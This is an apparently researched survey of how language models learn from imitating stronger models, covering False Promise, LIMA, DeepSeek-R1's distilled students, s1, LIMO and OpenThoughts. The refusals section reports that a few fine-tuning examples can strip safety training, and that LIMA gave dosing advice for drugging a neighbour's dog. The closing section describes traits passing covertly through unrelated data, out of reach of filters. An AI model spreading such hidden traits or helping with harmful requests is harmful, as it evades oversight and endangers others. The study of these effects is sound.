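Raters' standards have also changed. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1.26 million Arena votes on pairs of models that stayed the same between May 2023 and August 2024. On the same pairs, the share of voters who called both answers bad rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger model's share of votes that picked a winner showed no trend. Rankings from 2023 are therefore more reliable today than verdicts such as "excellent", which came from people who had only recently started using capable chatbots.

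### The False Promise study

The Berkeley group that built Koala had wondered how much its chatbot had learned from ChatGPT. For *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande and colleagues fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 and the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA on 0.3 million to 150 million tokens of imitation data. Their broad dataset combined about 50,000 conversations from ShareGPT, 27,000 ChatGPT answers from an existing research collection, and 10,000 exchanges with ChatGPT bots on Discord.

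They then paid 71 crowdworkers to compare the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts. Each pair was decided by a majority of three people, who didn't know which model was which. They rated about 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. This figure includes ties, so two equally good models would each score above 50%. The result was still impressive for a model with 13 billion parameters, and the researchers wrote that the quality had initially surprised them.

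Adding imitation data soon stopped improving the ratings from both people and GPT-4, but using a larger base model kept improving them. The models were also tested on MMLU, the programming test HumanEval, and Natural Questions, a set of factual questions with short answers. On these three tests, which have checkable answers, more broad imitation data left scores flat or pushed them below those of the untuned base model. A larger base model also improved these scores.

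Gudibande and colleagues left programming and non-English prompts out of the human comparison because crowdworkers couldn't review them reliably. That was reasonable, but it probably made the imitation models look better, since a program that doesn't run is harder to excuse than a vague paragraph.

### What the models copied

To explain why the raters' judgments differed from the benchmark results, the researchers measured how closely each model's answers resembled ChatGPT's in form. Two ChatGPT answers to the same question also differ, so the researchers used a second ChatGPT answer to set a rough upper limit on resemblance. The last column applies the gap formula, with that second answer as the teacher.

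| Measure | LLaMA | After 150M tokens of imitation | Second ChatGPT answer | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 81% | 83% | 97% |
| Gives a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 48% | 55% | 87% |
| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's answer | −0.11 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 94% |
| Overlap in individual words | 19.5 | 42.5 | 49.2 | 77% |
| Authoritative tone, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 98% | 98% | 100% |

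The imitation models learned tone fastest. After 20 million tokens, 99% of their answers sounded authoritative, while their use of lists was still at 50%.

In one example from the paper, ChatGPT and the imitation model answered a question about how actor-critic methods improve on REINFORCE, an older reinforcement learning algorithm. Both opened with an overview, listed several differences and closed with a summary. ChatGPT's answer was mostly correct. The researchers marked the imitation model's answer as completely inaccurate, but a reader who didn't know the subject would have had little reason to prefer either.

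### Broad and targeted imitation

Gudibande and colleagues also tried imitating ChatGPT on a single kind of task. They took ten questions with their answers from Natural Questions, such as who sang a particular song or when a team last won a title, and had ChatGPT write 6,000 similar pairs. The table gives the percentage of Natural Questions that each model answered correctly.

| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
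|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad imitation | 10 | 15 |
| Targeted imitation | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the gap to close was 31 − 20, or 11 points. Targeted imitation closed 27 − 20, or 7 of them:

$$g = \frac{27 - 20}{31 - 20} \approx 0.64$$

On the smaller model, training on broad imitation data lowered the score from 20 to 15, which widened the gap from 11 points to 16, or by about 45%. Training on targeted data closed 36% of the gap.

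The researchers concluded that copying one specific behaviour is far more feasible than copying ChatGPT as a whole. It is less clear what the targeted model learned. Some of its gain may have come from learning to be brief, because Natural Questions answers are scored as correct only if they exactly match the reference, and the answers in the 6,000 training examples were just a few words long. The paper describes the test as three-shot in one place and zero-shot in another, and a model with no examples in its prompt would have had more to gain from learning the format. The 6,000 generated questions also seem unlikely to have covered many of the facts in the test. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from LLaMA producing answers based on facts it had already learned.

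The same reasoning applies to the drop in benchmark scores after broad imitation. A model that has learned to reply in conversational paragraphs can score lower on an exact-match test without losing any knowledge. Gudibande and colleagues attributed the drop to a mismatch between conversational training data and the benchmarks.

### The explanation and its limits

Gudibande and colleagues argued that ChatGPT had more knowledge than LLaMA because OpenAI had a better base model. Their largest imitation dataset had 150 million tokens, or 0.015% of the trillion on which Meta pretrained these versions of LLaMA. They didn't think so little text could transfer the missing knowledge, and described fine-tuning as a way of teaching a model to extract knowledge it already has.

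This view also predicts that imitating a much stronger model can do harm. Suppose ChatGPT's answer gives the year a minor composer died, which LLaMA never learned. Training makes LLaMA more likely to give that year, although nothing it knows supports the answer. The habit of naming a year with confidence then carries over to the next question. John Schulman of OpenAI had made this argument shortly before, and the researchers cited it as a reason to avoid training on facts the student model doesn't know.

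They listed three things that could change their conclusion. ChatGPT's training data may have included some of the test questions, which would exaggerate its lead. They fine-tuned only on ChatGPT's answers, while someone else might use ChatGPT to compare and correct the student's own attempts. They also collected data in simple ways, without trying to find the questions the student would learn most from.

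Even if the result holds, some imitation is still possible. Targeted imitation worked, and the researchers didn't rule out broad imitation with a dataset closer in size to a pretraining corpus. They also thought that a group with an equally good base model could easily copy a rival's persona and behaviour without paying people to write answers. A company with a large lead in pretraining would be fairly safe from imitation, but one that had only fine-tuned somebody else's model on private data would not.

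The finding that broad imitation never raised benchmark scores is the weakest part of the study, because other groups got different results. LMSYS fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on different amounts of ShareGPT data:

| Tokens of ShareGPT data | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 2.74 |
| 4.8 million | 37.3 | 5.95 |
| 184 million | 44.1 | 6.04 |
| 370 million | 47.1 | 6.00 |

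Here, more imitation data clearly raised MMLU. *How Far Can Camels Go?* likewise reports a seven-point gain from training the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on ShareGPT. Gudibande and colleagues used less data than LMSYS's largest run, but LMSYS had already gained nine points with 184 million tokens, so quantity alone probably doesn't explain the difference. Nobody seems to have isolated the cause. The claim that imitation closes "little to none of the gap" is too strong as a general rule, but even in LMSYS's best case, about two thirds of the gap to GPT-3.5 remained.

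The last column supports the Berkeley group's account of the judges. The scores GPT-4 gave hardly changed after the first 3,000 conversations, while MMLU scores rose by another ten points, so a judge who saw only the answers would have missed most of the extra data's effect.

### LIMA and the superficial alignment hypothesis

If imitation mostly teaches style, it may not need many examples, or a stronger model to write them. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a project led from Meta, tested this in the same month as the False Promise study. The researchers fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 examples: 400 answers from the question site Stack Exchange, 200 wikiHow articles, 150 stories from Reddit, 50 tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions and 200 answers that they wrote themselves in a consistent, helpful tone.

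"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model's knowledge and capabilities are "learnt almost entirely during pretraining" and that later training only teaches the model which of its many possible formats to use with people.

Crowdworkers compared LIMA's answers to 300 prompts with those of other models. They rated LIMA's answer as equal or better in 43% of cases against GPT-4, 58% against Google's Bard and 65% against text-davinci-003. LIMA also did better than a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA trained on Alpaca's data, which had 52 times as many examples. More data didn't seem to help much. When a 7-billion-parameter model was trained on 16 times as many Stack Exchange examples, ChatGPT rated its answers about the same.

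LIMA's 1,000 training examples included no conversations, and it failed on 15 of 42 turns in ten test conversations. When its training included 30 conversations, it failed on 1 of 46 turns. Thirty examples are very unlikely to have taught the model what a conversation is.

LIMA strengthens the case that outsiders could give a model a chatbot's style without copying an existing chatbot, because no chatbot wrote its training data. But its success depended on a large base model that only a company could afford to train, and its evidence came from the kind of comparison that had made Vicuna look almost equal to ChatGPT.

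Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) demonstrated the second problem in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*. They fine-tuned one copy of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 school mathematics problems from GSM8K. On the GSM8K test, the LIMA version got 14.7% right and the mathematics version 46.5%. But when GPT-4o judged the same answers using LIMA's own prompt, it preferred the less accurate LIMA version 84.4% of the time and the mathematics version 0.24% of the time.

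They also tracked each type of mistake as the amount of mathematics data grew. Formatting errors levelled off after about 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, but reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling up to the full set of 7,500. The researchers called the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification". Their result shows that fine-tuning can keep improving a model beyond the first few examples, but the extra examples might still be making an existing skill more reliable.

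Zhao and colleagues challenged another part of LIMA, its careful choice of examples. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 on the 1,000 longest answers in Alpaca's dataset. With GPT-4 as the judge, this model won 46.3% of comparisons against one trained on LIMA's data and lost 28.3%. The two models wrote answers of similar length, so a preference for long answers can't be the main reason. The model also beat one trained on all 52,000 of Alpaca's examples, and people preferred it to that model in 71% of 425 comparisons. Most of Alpaca's data apparently did little to improve the model's answers, or made them worse.

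### Orca's reply

Another response to the False Promise study was to collect more detailed answers from the teacher model. Most answers in Alpaca's data are short and give a student model little of the reasoning behind them. In *Orca* (2023), Mukherjee, Mitra and colleagues at Microsoft prompted GPT-4 and ChatGPT to explain their answers step by step, using tasks from Google's FLAN collection. They fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on about five million explained answers from ChatGPT and then one million from GPT-4.

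Orca more than doubled Vicuna's score on the reasoning tasks of BIG-Bench Hard and roughly matched ChatGPT's, but remained well behind GPT-4. These scores were much better evidence of copied capability than a contest judged by GPT-4, and they fit Gudibande and colleagues' concession that a far larger and more varied dataset might work. However, Orca's training data had both richer answers than Alpaca's and about a hundred times as many, so the result doesn't show how much each change contributed. The comparison with Vicuna also doesn't show how well the untuned LLaMA could have done with a good prompt.

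### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, found a way to measure how much of a chatbot's advantage is manner. A language model first turns the text so far into a list of numbers, *h*. Its output layer, *W*, then converts these into a score for every possible next token:

$$\ell = W h$$

The researchers trained only *W* in the base version of LLaMA-2 to match the probabilities of LLaMA-2-Chat, which Meta had tuned as an assistant. Everything that computes *h* stayed fixed, so the training could change which words the model chose but not how it interpreted the text.

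On average over two model sizes, the adjustment recovered 78% of the chat model's gain in truthfulness and 58% of its gain on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems. The 13-billion-parameter base model got 6.6% of these problems right, the adjusted model 22.6% and the chat model 32.4%. One problem asked for the total price of three kinds of pastry. The base model only added the prices per dozen. The adjusted model set out the three multiplications correctly, as the chat model did, but added $204, $160 and $330 to get $894 instead of $694.

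Style and capability are harder to separate than participants in the debate over imitation assumed. Writing out the steps is a matter of style, but it is also how the adjusted model got more problems right. An imitation model that learns to do this becomes more accurate, within the limits of its own arithmetic.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, tried to settle what the hypothesis means. They asked how much information someone must add to a model with parameters θ before it reaches a score δ on a task *T*. Formally, this is the length of the shortest program *P* that does so when it can use the model:

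$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\, \text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta \,\}$$

A program might contain a prompt, training examples or parameter changes, all in compressed form. The hypothesis is then that, for many difficult tasks, a short program is enough once the pretrained model is available.

For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, a program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the score on GSM8K to 72.2%. Without a program, none of the three pretrained models in the study had scored above 29.6%. With a program the size of an ordinary image file, Olmo 3 reached 78.4%, and much longer programs barely improved on that. The researchers took these results as support for the hypothesis. They answered Raghavendra and colleagues by making the target score part of the definition, since a task that needs little information for a good score can need far more for a perfect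 one.

This makes the hypothesis clearer but also easier to satisfy, because the researchers chose not to say how short a program must be or how high it must score. One of their results also suggests that later training does more than bring out abilities the model already has. The best GSM8K score they could get from the pretrained SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, was 58.4%, and the model scored 82.8% after its developers' full post-training. That training included GSM8K problems, and a better program for the pretrained model may exist, so the difference isn't a reliable measure of new capability.

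### Refusals

The imitation models also copied ChatGPT's habit of declining some requests. Gudibande and colleagues tested them on prompts that tend to draw out toxic text. The models' output was much less toxic than that of their base models, and became less toxic still with more imitation data, because they had learned to abstain as ChatGPT did. OpenAI had carefully trained ChatGPT to behave this way, and the imitation models picked up the behaviour along with the lists and summary paragraphs.

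LIMA learned some of it from only 13 refusals its developers wrote. It responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. It did worst when the intent was implicit. For example, when a user planned to quiet a neighbour's dog by slipping something into its food, LIMA recommended an antihistamine and explained the available doses.

The adjusted output layer in Chen, Perin and colleagues' experiment recovered all of LLaMA-2-Chat's advantage on tests of safety and toxicity, compared with 58% of its advantage in mathematics. Refusing apparently depends almost entirely on how an answer begins. The same study found that fine-tuning LLaMA-2 on LIMA's data made it slightly more harmful. The 7-billion-parameter version's harmfulness score rose from 3.84 to 4.63, compared with 1.00 for the chat model. The fine-tuned model had learned to be helpful, and the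 13 refusals in the data were not enough to stop it from helping with harmful requests. Fine-tuning on as few as ten examples can also undo a model's safety training, according to earlier work that the study cites.

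## Training on a stronger model's reasoning

Alpaca and Vicuna were trained on finished answers, which seldom showed how the teacher had reached them. In late 2024, companies began to release reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before answering. Some let users read those steps, so student models could be trained on them as well as on the answers. Within months, small models trained this way were solving competition problems that GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main chat model, mostly got wrong. The False Promise study had found that broad imitation brought almost no gain on tests with checkable answers, so these results are a reason to re-examine what a student model can learn from its teacher.

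### What a trace adds to an answer

Take an invented problem. A shop sells pens at three for $2 and gives 25% off an order of 18. What does the order cost? A training example with only the final answer has this target:

> $9.

A reasoning trace for the same problem might read:

> Eighteen pens make six groups of three. Each group costs $2, so the full price is $12. A quarter of 12 is 3, and 12 − 3 = 9. Three quarters of 12 is also 9, which confirms the result. The order costs $9.

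With the short target, the loss covers only a token or two. The student can lower it by memorising that the answer to this question is 9, and the example doesn't show how to reach that answer. With the trace, the loss covers every step, and each step is easy to predict from the ones before it.

Traces also help when the student is in use. A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so a model that answers immediately has to get from the question to "9" in one go. A model that writes out steps gets more computation and can build on its earlier results. If *z* is a possible trace, the probability of answer *y* to question *x* is

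$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_z p(z \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, z)$$

Suppose a model answers correctly 90% of the time after writing a sound reasoning trace and 5% of the time otherwise. If it writes sound traces for 10% of problems, it gets 13.5% right. If training raises that share to 80%, it gets 73% right, although it is no better at getting from a sound trace to the correct answer. A large gain in accuracy can therefore come from a change in how the model approaches problems.

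### Collecting the traces

Developers start with hard problems that have known answers. They have the teacher attempt each problem several times, and a program compares each final answer with the known one or runs the teacher's code against tests. They discard the failures and fine-tune the student on the remaining traces and answers, using the ordinary supervised loss. A teacher that solves a problem 20% of the time has a 97% chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts, so the data can include problems that the teacher usually gets wrong. Because the program checks only the result, a trace with faulty logic can survive if its answer happens to be right.

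DeepSeek, a Chinese follower company, used this procedure while building R1, an open-weight reasoning model released in January 2025. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company collected about 600,000 correct reasoning examples, nearly all in mathematics and programming. Where a simple rule couldn't check an answer, an earlier DeepSeek model compared it with the reference answer. The company also removed traces that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code. It then added about 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing, translation and answering factual questions.

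The mathematics examples averaged about 6,100 tokens each, and the whole set came to 4.3 billion tokens, nearly 30 times the size of the largest imitation dataset in the False Promise study. DeepSeek estimated that creating the set took 5,000 GPU-hours, or $10,000. Training the teacher, R1, took 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000. That figure includes the cost of the data but not of pretraining R1's base model on 14.8 trillion tokens.

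### DeepSeek's distilled models

DeepSeek fine-tuned six smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families on the 800,000 examples and gave them no reinforcement learning afterwards. It generated the reasoning examples before the last stages of R1's training, so the teacher was an intermediate version of R1 rather than the final model.

The table gives the percentage each model got right on its first attempt. AIME 2024 has 30 problems from a competition for strong American high-school students, with whole-number answers from 0 to 999. GPQA Diamond has 198 PhD-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench has programming problems.

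| Model | Starting model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled 1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Distilled 7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Distilled 8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 50.4 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Distilled 14B | Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Distilled 32B | Qwen2.5-32B | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Distilled 70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70.0 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
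| R1 | DeepSeek-V3-Base | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| GPT-4o | – | 9.3 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

The smallest student solved three times as many AIME problems as GPT-4o but scored much lower on GPQA. AIME requires only school mathematics and careful reasoning, whereas GPQA also requires knowing a great many facts. A model with 1.5 billion parameters can learn to reason carefully from another model's traces, but it apparently can't learn graduate-level science from them.

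### Distillation and reinforcement learning on the same base

R1 itself had learned to reason mainly by reinforcement learning. In this method, the model writes 16 answers to each problem and a program gives each answer a reward *r*, which in the simplest case is 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. Training then encourages or discourages each answer in proportion to

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

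If 4 of the 16 answers are right, each right answer gets about 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, the rewards are identical and the model learns nothing from the problem. A weak model gets every answer wrong on most hard problems. DeepSeek found no meaningful improvement on AIME in its early attempts with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters. The same method raised the AIME score of DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters, from 15.6% to 77.9%.

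DeepSeek tested whether a mid-sized model could do without a teacher model by running reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-32B for more than 10,000 steps, with 512 answers per step. The resulting model scored 47.0% on AIME. The distilled version of the same base model scored 72.6%, and it also led by 7 points on GPQA and 17 on LiveCodeBench.

A much larger model has already found good reasoning traces by trial and error, so a student that learns from them doesn't have to. The comparison leaves out the compute used in that search. It therefore shows that copying reasoning takes less compute than discovering it, which helps only those who have a teacher to copy. *DeepSeek-R1* similarly concludes that distillation is economical but that going beyond the current limits may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

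### Reasoning from a thousand examples

Outsiders soon showed that a student could improve with far less data. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a model built mostly at Stanford and the University of Washington by a group that included Tatsunori Hashimoto, who had worked on Alpaca. The group collected 59,029 questions and used Google's API to get a reasoning trace and an answer to each from Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. This was imitation, as Alpaca had been, because the group had access only to the text that a proprietary model produced.

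They then cut the set to 1,000 questions. They dropped badly formatted questions and any that either the 7-billion or the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model could already solve. From the rest they sampled across 50 subject areas, favouring questions with long reasoning traces, which they took as a sign of difficulty. They didn't require correct answers because they wanted the student to learn the reasoning process. An automatic grader judged only 53.6% of the answers correct.

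Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these examples took 26 minutes on 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or about 7 GPU-hours. At the $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumed for a similar chip, the training would cost about $14, excluding the cost of the traces. The model's AIME score rose from 26.7% to 50.0%, compared with 60.0% for the teacher.

Muennighoff and colleagues raised the model's AIME score a little further, to 56.7%, without more training, using a method they called budget forcing. When the model tried to end its reasoning, they blocked the end marker and added the word "Wait". In their example, the model counts two r's in "raspberry", then rereads the question after the added "Wait" and finds three.

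The choice of examples seemed to matter. Training on a thousand examples chosen at random gave 36.7% on AIME, and a thousand chosen only for variety gave 26.7%, no better than the untuned model. Training on all 59,000 used 394 GPU-hours and gave 53.3%. But the test had only 30 problems, so each was worth 3.3 points, and the paper's confidence interval for the difference between the full set and the selected thousand ran from −13 to +20 points. The other 58,000 examples could therefore have been useless or quite helpful.

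*LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used only 817 training examples. The researchers, based at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and other Chinese institutions, started with tens of millions of problems and kept those that even strong reasoning models often failed. The solutions came from several sources, including human experts, R1, DeepSeek's distilled 32B model and variants of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They kept correct solutions that explained the difficult steps at length and included frequent checks. After training on these, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scored 57.1% on AIME, up from 16.5%. That baseline is ten points below the one in *s1* for the same model, which is another sign of how noisy a 30-problem test is.

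Ye and colleagues also tuned the same model on 100,000 problems from NuminaMath, a public collection with ordinary step-by-step solutions, and its AIME score fell to 6.5%. The abstract of *LIMO* measures its headline gain from this lower score, "from 6.5% to 57.1%", which makes the improvement look bigger than it was. Since the score fell, steps alone evidently don't make worked solutions helpful. The most useful traces seem to include the checking and second thoughts that a polished solution leaves out.

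This table lists the models built on Qwen2.5-32B. DeepSeek started from the base version, and the other two groups started from the version Alibaba had already tuned to follow instructions. The untuned scores come from *s1*, whose own score is without budget forcing.

| Training | Teacher | Examples | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Instruct version) | – | – | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
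| Reinforcement learning | None | – | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 |
| s1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 1,000 | 50.0 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
| LIMO | Several, including R1 | 817 | 57.1 | 94.8 | 66.7 |
| DeepSeek's distillation | R1 | 800,000 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |

Training on a thousand traces worked about as well as reinforcement learning with five million attempts. Training on 800,000 traces was clearly better only on AIME. On MATH-500, a set of somewhat easier competition problems, the thousand traces worked nearly as well.

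### OpenThoughts and the value of more data

*OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) used a smaller student, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and reached nearly the opposite conclusion about quantity. The project, a collaboration between ten universities and several companies, research centres and nonprofits, released increasingly large public datasets of reasoning traces.

| Model | Training examples | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond |
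|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bespoke-Stratos-7B | 17,000 | 14.3 | 12.7 | 31.8 |
| OpenThinker-7B | 114,000 | 29.3 | 25.3 | 44.1 |
| OpenThinker2-7B | 1 million | 60.7 | 38.7 | 47.0 |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 1.2 million | 69.0 | 53.3 | 53.7 |

The recipe improved as the dataset grew, so dataset size doesn't explain the whole increase in scores. But within each recipe that Guha and colleagues tested, scores also rose as they increased the number of examples from 316 to 31,600. Training may only need to bring out reasoning ability that a 32-billion-parameter model already has, while a 7-billion-parameter model still has much to learn.

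The group ran more than 1,000 controlled experiments to choose the recipe, usually with 31,600 examples each. Several results went against common practice:

- **Checking answers.** Removing wrong answers brought no significant benefit. In mathematics, training on answers that a GPT model had verified gave an average score of 40.0, against 41.6 for a random selection.
- **Choosing a teacher.** QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model from Alibaba, was a better teacher than R1, although R1 beat it by 8 points on GPQA and 23 on another science test. With QwQ's traces for mathematics problems, the student averaged 44.2, compared with 41.6 with R1's.
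- **Variety.** One or two good sources of questions worked better than 16, and asking the teacher for 16 answers to the same question worked about as well as collecting more questions.

Guha and colleagues didn't establish why QwQ was the better teacher. QwQ comes from the same model family as the student, so its traces may have been closer to the student's own output and therefore easier to learn.

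OpenThinker3 beat DeepSeek's distilled 7B model by 15 points on AIME 2025 and 20.5 on GPQA. The GPQA margin is uncertain because Guha and colleagues measured DeepSeek's model at 33.2%, while DeepSeek had reported 49.1%. Using DeepSeek's figure would shrink the lead to under five points. Even so, a project led largely by academics at least matched a company's model of the same size, using public data and an open-weight teacher.

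### New capability or better use of the old

The False Promise study had concluded that fine-tuning mostly teaches a model to extract knowledge it already has. Muennighoff and colleagues explained *s1* in much the same way. They suggested that Qwen had probably been trained on large amounts of reasoning in pretraining, so the ability was already present and fine-tuning on their 1,000 examples "just activates it". They called this a hypothesis, but *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which presents the s1 experiments again, treats it as an established result.

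The best evidence for it in these projects comes from changing the base model. Ye and colleagues trained Qwen1.5-32B-Chat on the same 817 examples. This model has as many parameters as its Qwen2.5 successor, but its pretraining included less mathematical material, of lower quality. After tuning, it scored 10.0% on AIME, lower than the newer model had scored before tuning. So most of LIMO's impressive performance came from Alibaba's pretraining. Because s1, LIMO, OpenThinker and four of DeepSeek's six students all used Qwen2.5, the same traces may not help other base models as much.

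A more direct test is to give a model many attempts at each problem. If it solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts, known as pass@*k*, is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

A trained model can be far more reliable than its base model and still be able to solve fewer problems. On a test with two problems, for example, the base model might solve one 10% of the time and the other 2% of the time, while the trained model solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. On a single attempt, the trained model averages 45% and the base model 6%. With 128 attempts per problem, the base model's average chance of solving each problem at least once is 96%, while the trained model's can't exceed 50%.

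Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that models trained by reinforcement learning solved more problems than their base models when allowed one or a few attempts, but fewer as the number of attempts grew into the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts at each problem. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this, because when the researchers read the base model's working on 25 hard problems it had sometimes solved, they found at least one sound solution to 24 of them.

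Yue and colleagues report that distilled models often solved problems that their base models couldn't solve even with many attempts, so the teacher had given them something new. This is the strongest evidence against the view that a student only learns to use abilities it already had. But the gain depends on what the teacher's traces contain. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) attributes the gain to new knowledge in the teacher's text rather than new patterns of reasoning.

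Which explanation is right may depend on the amount of data. A few hundred traces can't teach a model much mathematics, so the gains in *s1* and *LIMO* must come largely from the base model. DeepSeek's 4.3 billion tokens could teach a good deal, particularly since they concentrate on two subjects. Gudibande and colleagues had allowed for this possibility in 2023.

Facts still seem to transfer less well than methods. DeepSeek's 32B student closed 86% of the gap between Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and R1 on AIME, and 58% on GPQA. In 2023, Vicuna closed 22% of its gap to GPT-3.5 on MMLU. The tests differ too much to compare exactly, but the 2023 conclusion now looks too pessimistic for any subject where careful reasoning matters more than recall.

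The finding about reinforcement learning is less certain. Many of the models that Yue and colleagues tested were trained on small sets of fairly easy problems, and the researchers thought that larger-scale training might do better. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a suitable curriculum of problems can take a model beyond the abilities of its base model. If so, distillation would not be the only method that adds new abilities, though it would still cost less.

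The distinction can also matter less in practice than it seems. A base model that solves a problem once in 100 attempts is of little use to someone who can't tell which attempt is right. Training that makes the model right most of the time gives that person an ability they didn't have, wherever it came from.

### Letting the teacher grade the student's attempts

In all the projects above, the student learns from text it didn't generate, so it is never trained on its own mistakes. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023) describes on-policy distillation, in which the student generates the answer and the teacher scores each token.

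At each position in the student's text, both models compute probabilities for the next token. One common version of the loss is

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\left[\sum_t \sum_v p_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \log \frac{p_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})}{p_{\text{teacher}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})}\right]$$

where *v* runs over the vocabulary and *y*_{<t} is what the student has written so far. The inner sum is zero when the two models agree and grows when the student favours tokens that the teacher considers unlikely.

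In the pens example, suppose the student has written "A quarter of 12 is" and gives "4" a probability of 0.6 and "3" a probability of 0.4, while the teacher gives them 0.02 and 0.98. The loss at that position is 0.6 × log(0.6/0.02) + 0.4 × log(0.4/0.98), or about 1.68. The loss is close to zero where both models give similar probabilities, so training mainly corrects the token where the student went wrong. Reinforcement learning with an answer checker would only mark the whole attempt as wrong.

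The method needs the teacher's probabilities, which rules out imitation. In its simple form, it also requires the two models to share a vocabulary. A company can use it with its own models, and outsiders can use it with an open-weight teacher. The method also can't correct a step that the student never tries. If the student always approaches a problem in the wrong way, the teacher must score text unlike anything it would write, and its probabilities may be a poor guide.

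In 2026, researchers were still working out when the method succeeds. *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (2026) examines where it helps and where it hurts, and *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers* (2026) covers students that don't improve. *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?* (2026) returns to the old question about imitation and considers whether the student really learns from its teacher or improves itself with the teacher as a noisy guide.

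### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student may also pick up traits that nobody can see in the training text. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect, which they called subliminal learning, in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the experiment, in which the researchers told a teacher model that it was obsessed with cats, then had it continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". The output never mentioned cats. After fine-tuning on these numbers, a student sometimes gave answers such as "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" when asked about its favourite animal.

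Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also in a small Qwen model. It generally depended on the teacher and the student having the same base. A short calculation suggests why. Let both models start from the same parameters, and let *δ* be the small change that gave the teacher its trait. Let *J* describe how the model's outputs on the number sequences respond to small changes in its parameters. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about *Jδ*. A small training step that brings the student's outputs closer moves its parameters in the direction *J*ᵀ*Jδ*, and

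$$\delta \cdot (J^\top J \delta) = \lVert J\delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

So the step never points away from the teacher's change, whatever the data are about. If the two models start from different parameters, *δ* has no particular meaning for the student and the argument fails. Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem of this kind. It covers only small steps and direct matching of outputs, so it shows how a trait could pass between models but doesn't predict how strong the effect will be.

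The 2026 paper's title attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by leaving the original parameters fixed and training a small set of added ones. If that is right, ordinary fine-tuning of all the parameters should carry less risk. But OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so this explanation is hard to test on the GPT models, where the effect was most reliable.

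Checking for correct answers or searching the text for signs of such a trait wouldn't remove it. That would matter more if the teacher's hidden trait were more harmful than a fondness for cats. Most of the reasoning projects avoided the conditions for passing on such a trait, since Gemini and R1 don't share a base model with Qwen. LIMO is a partial exception, because some of its solutions came from variants of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the same model that Ye and colleagues then trained.

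## Large-scale copying by companies and attempts to stop it

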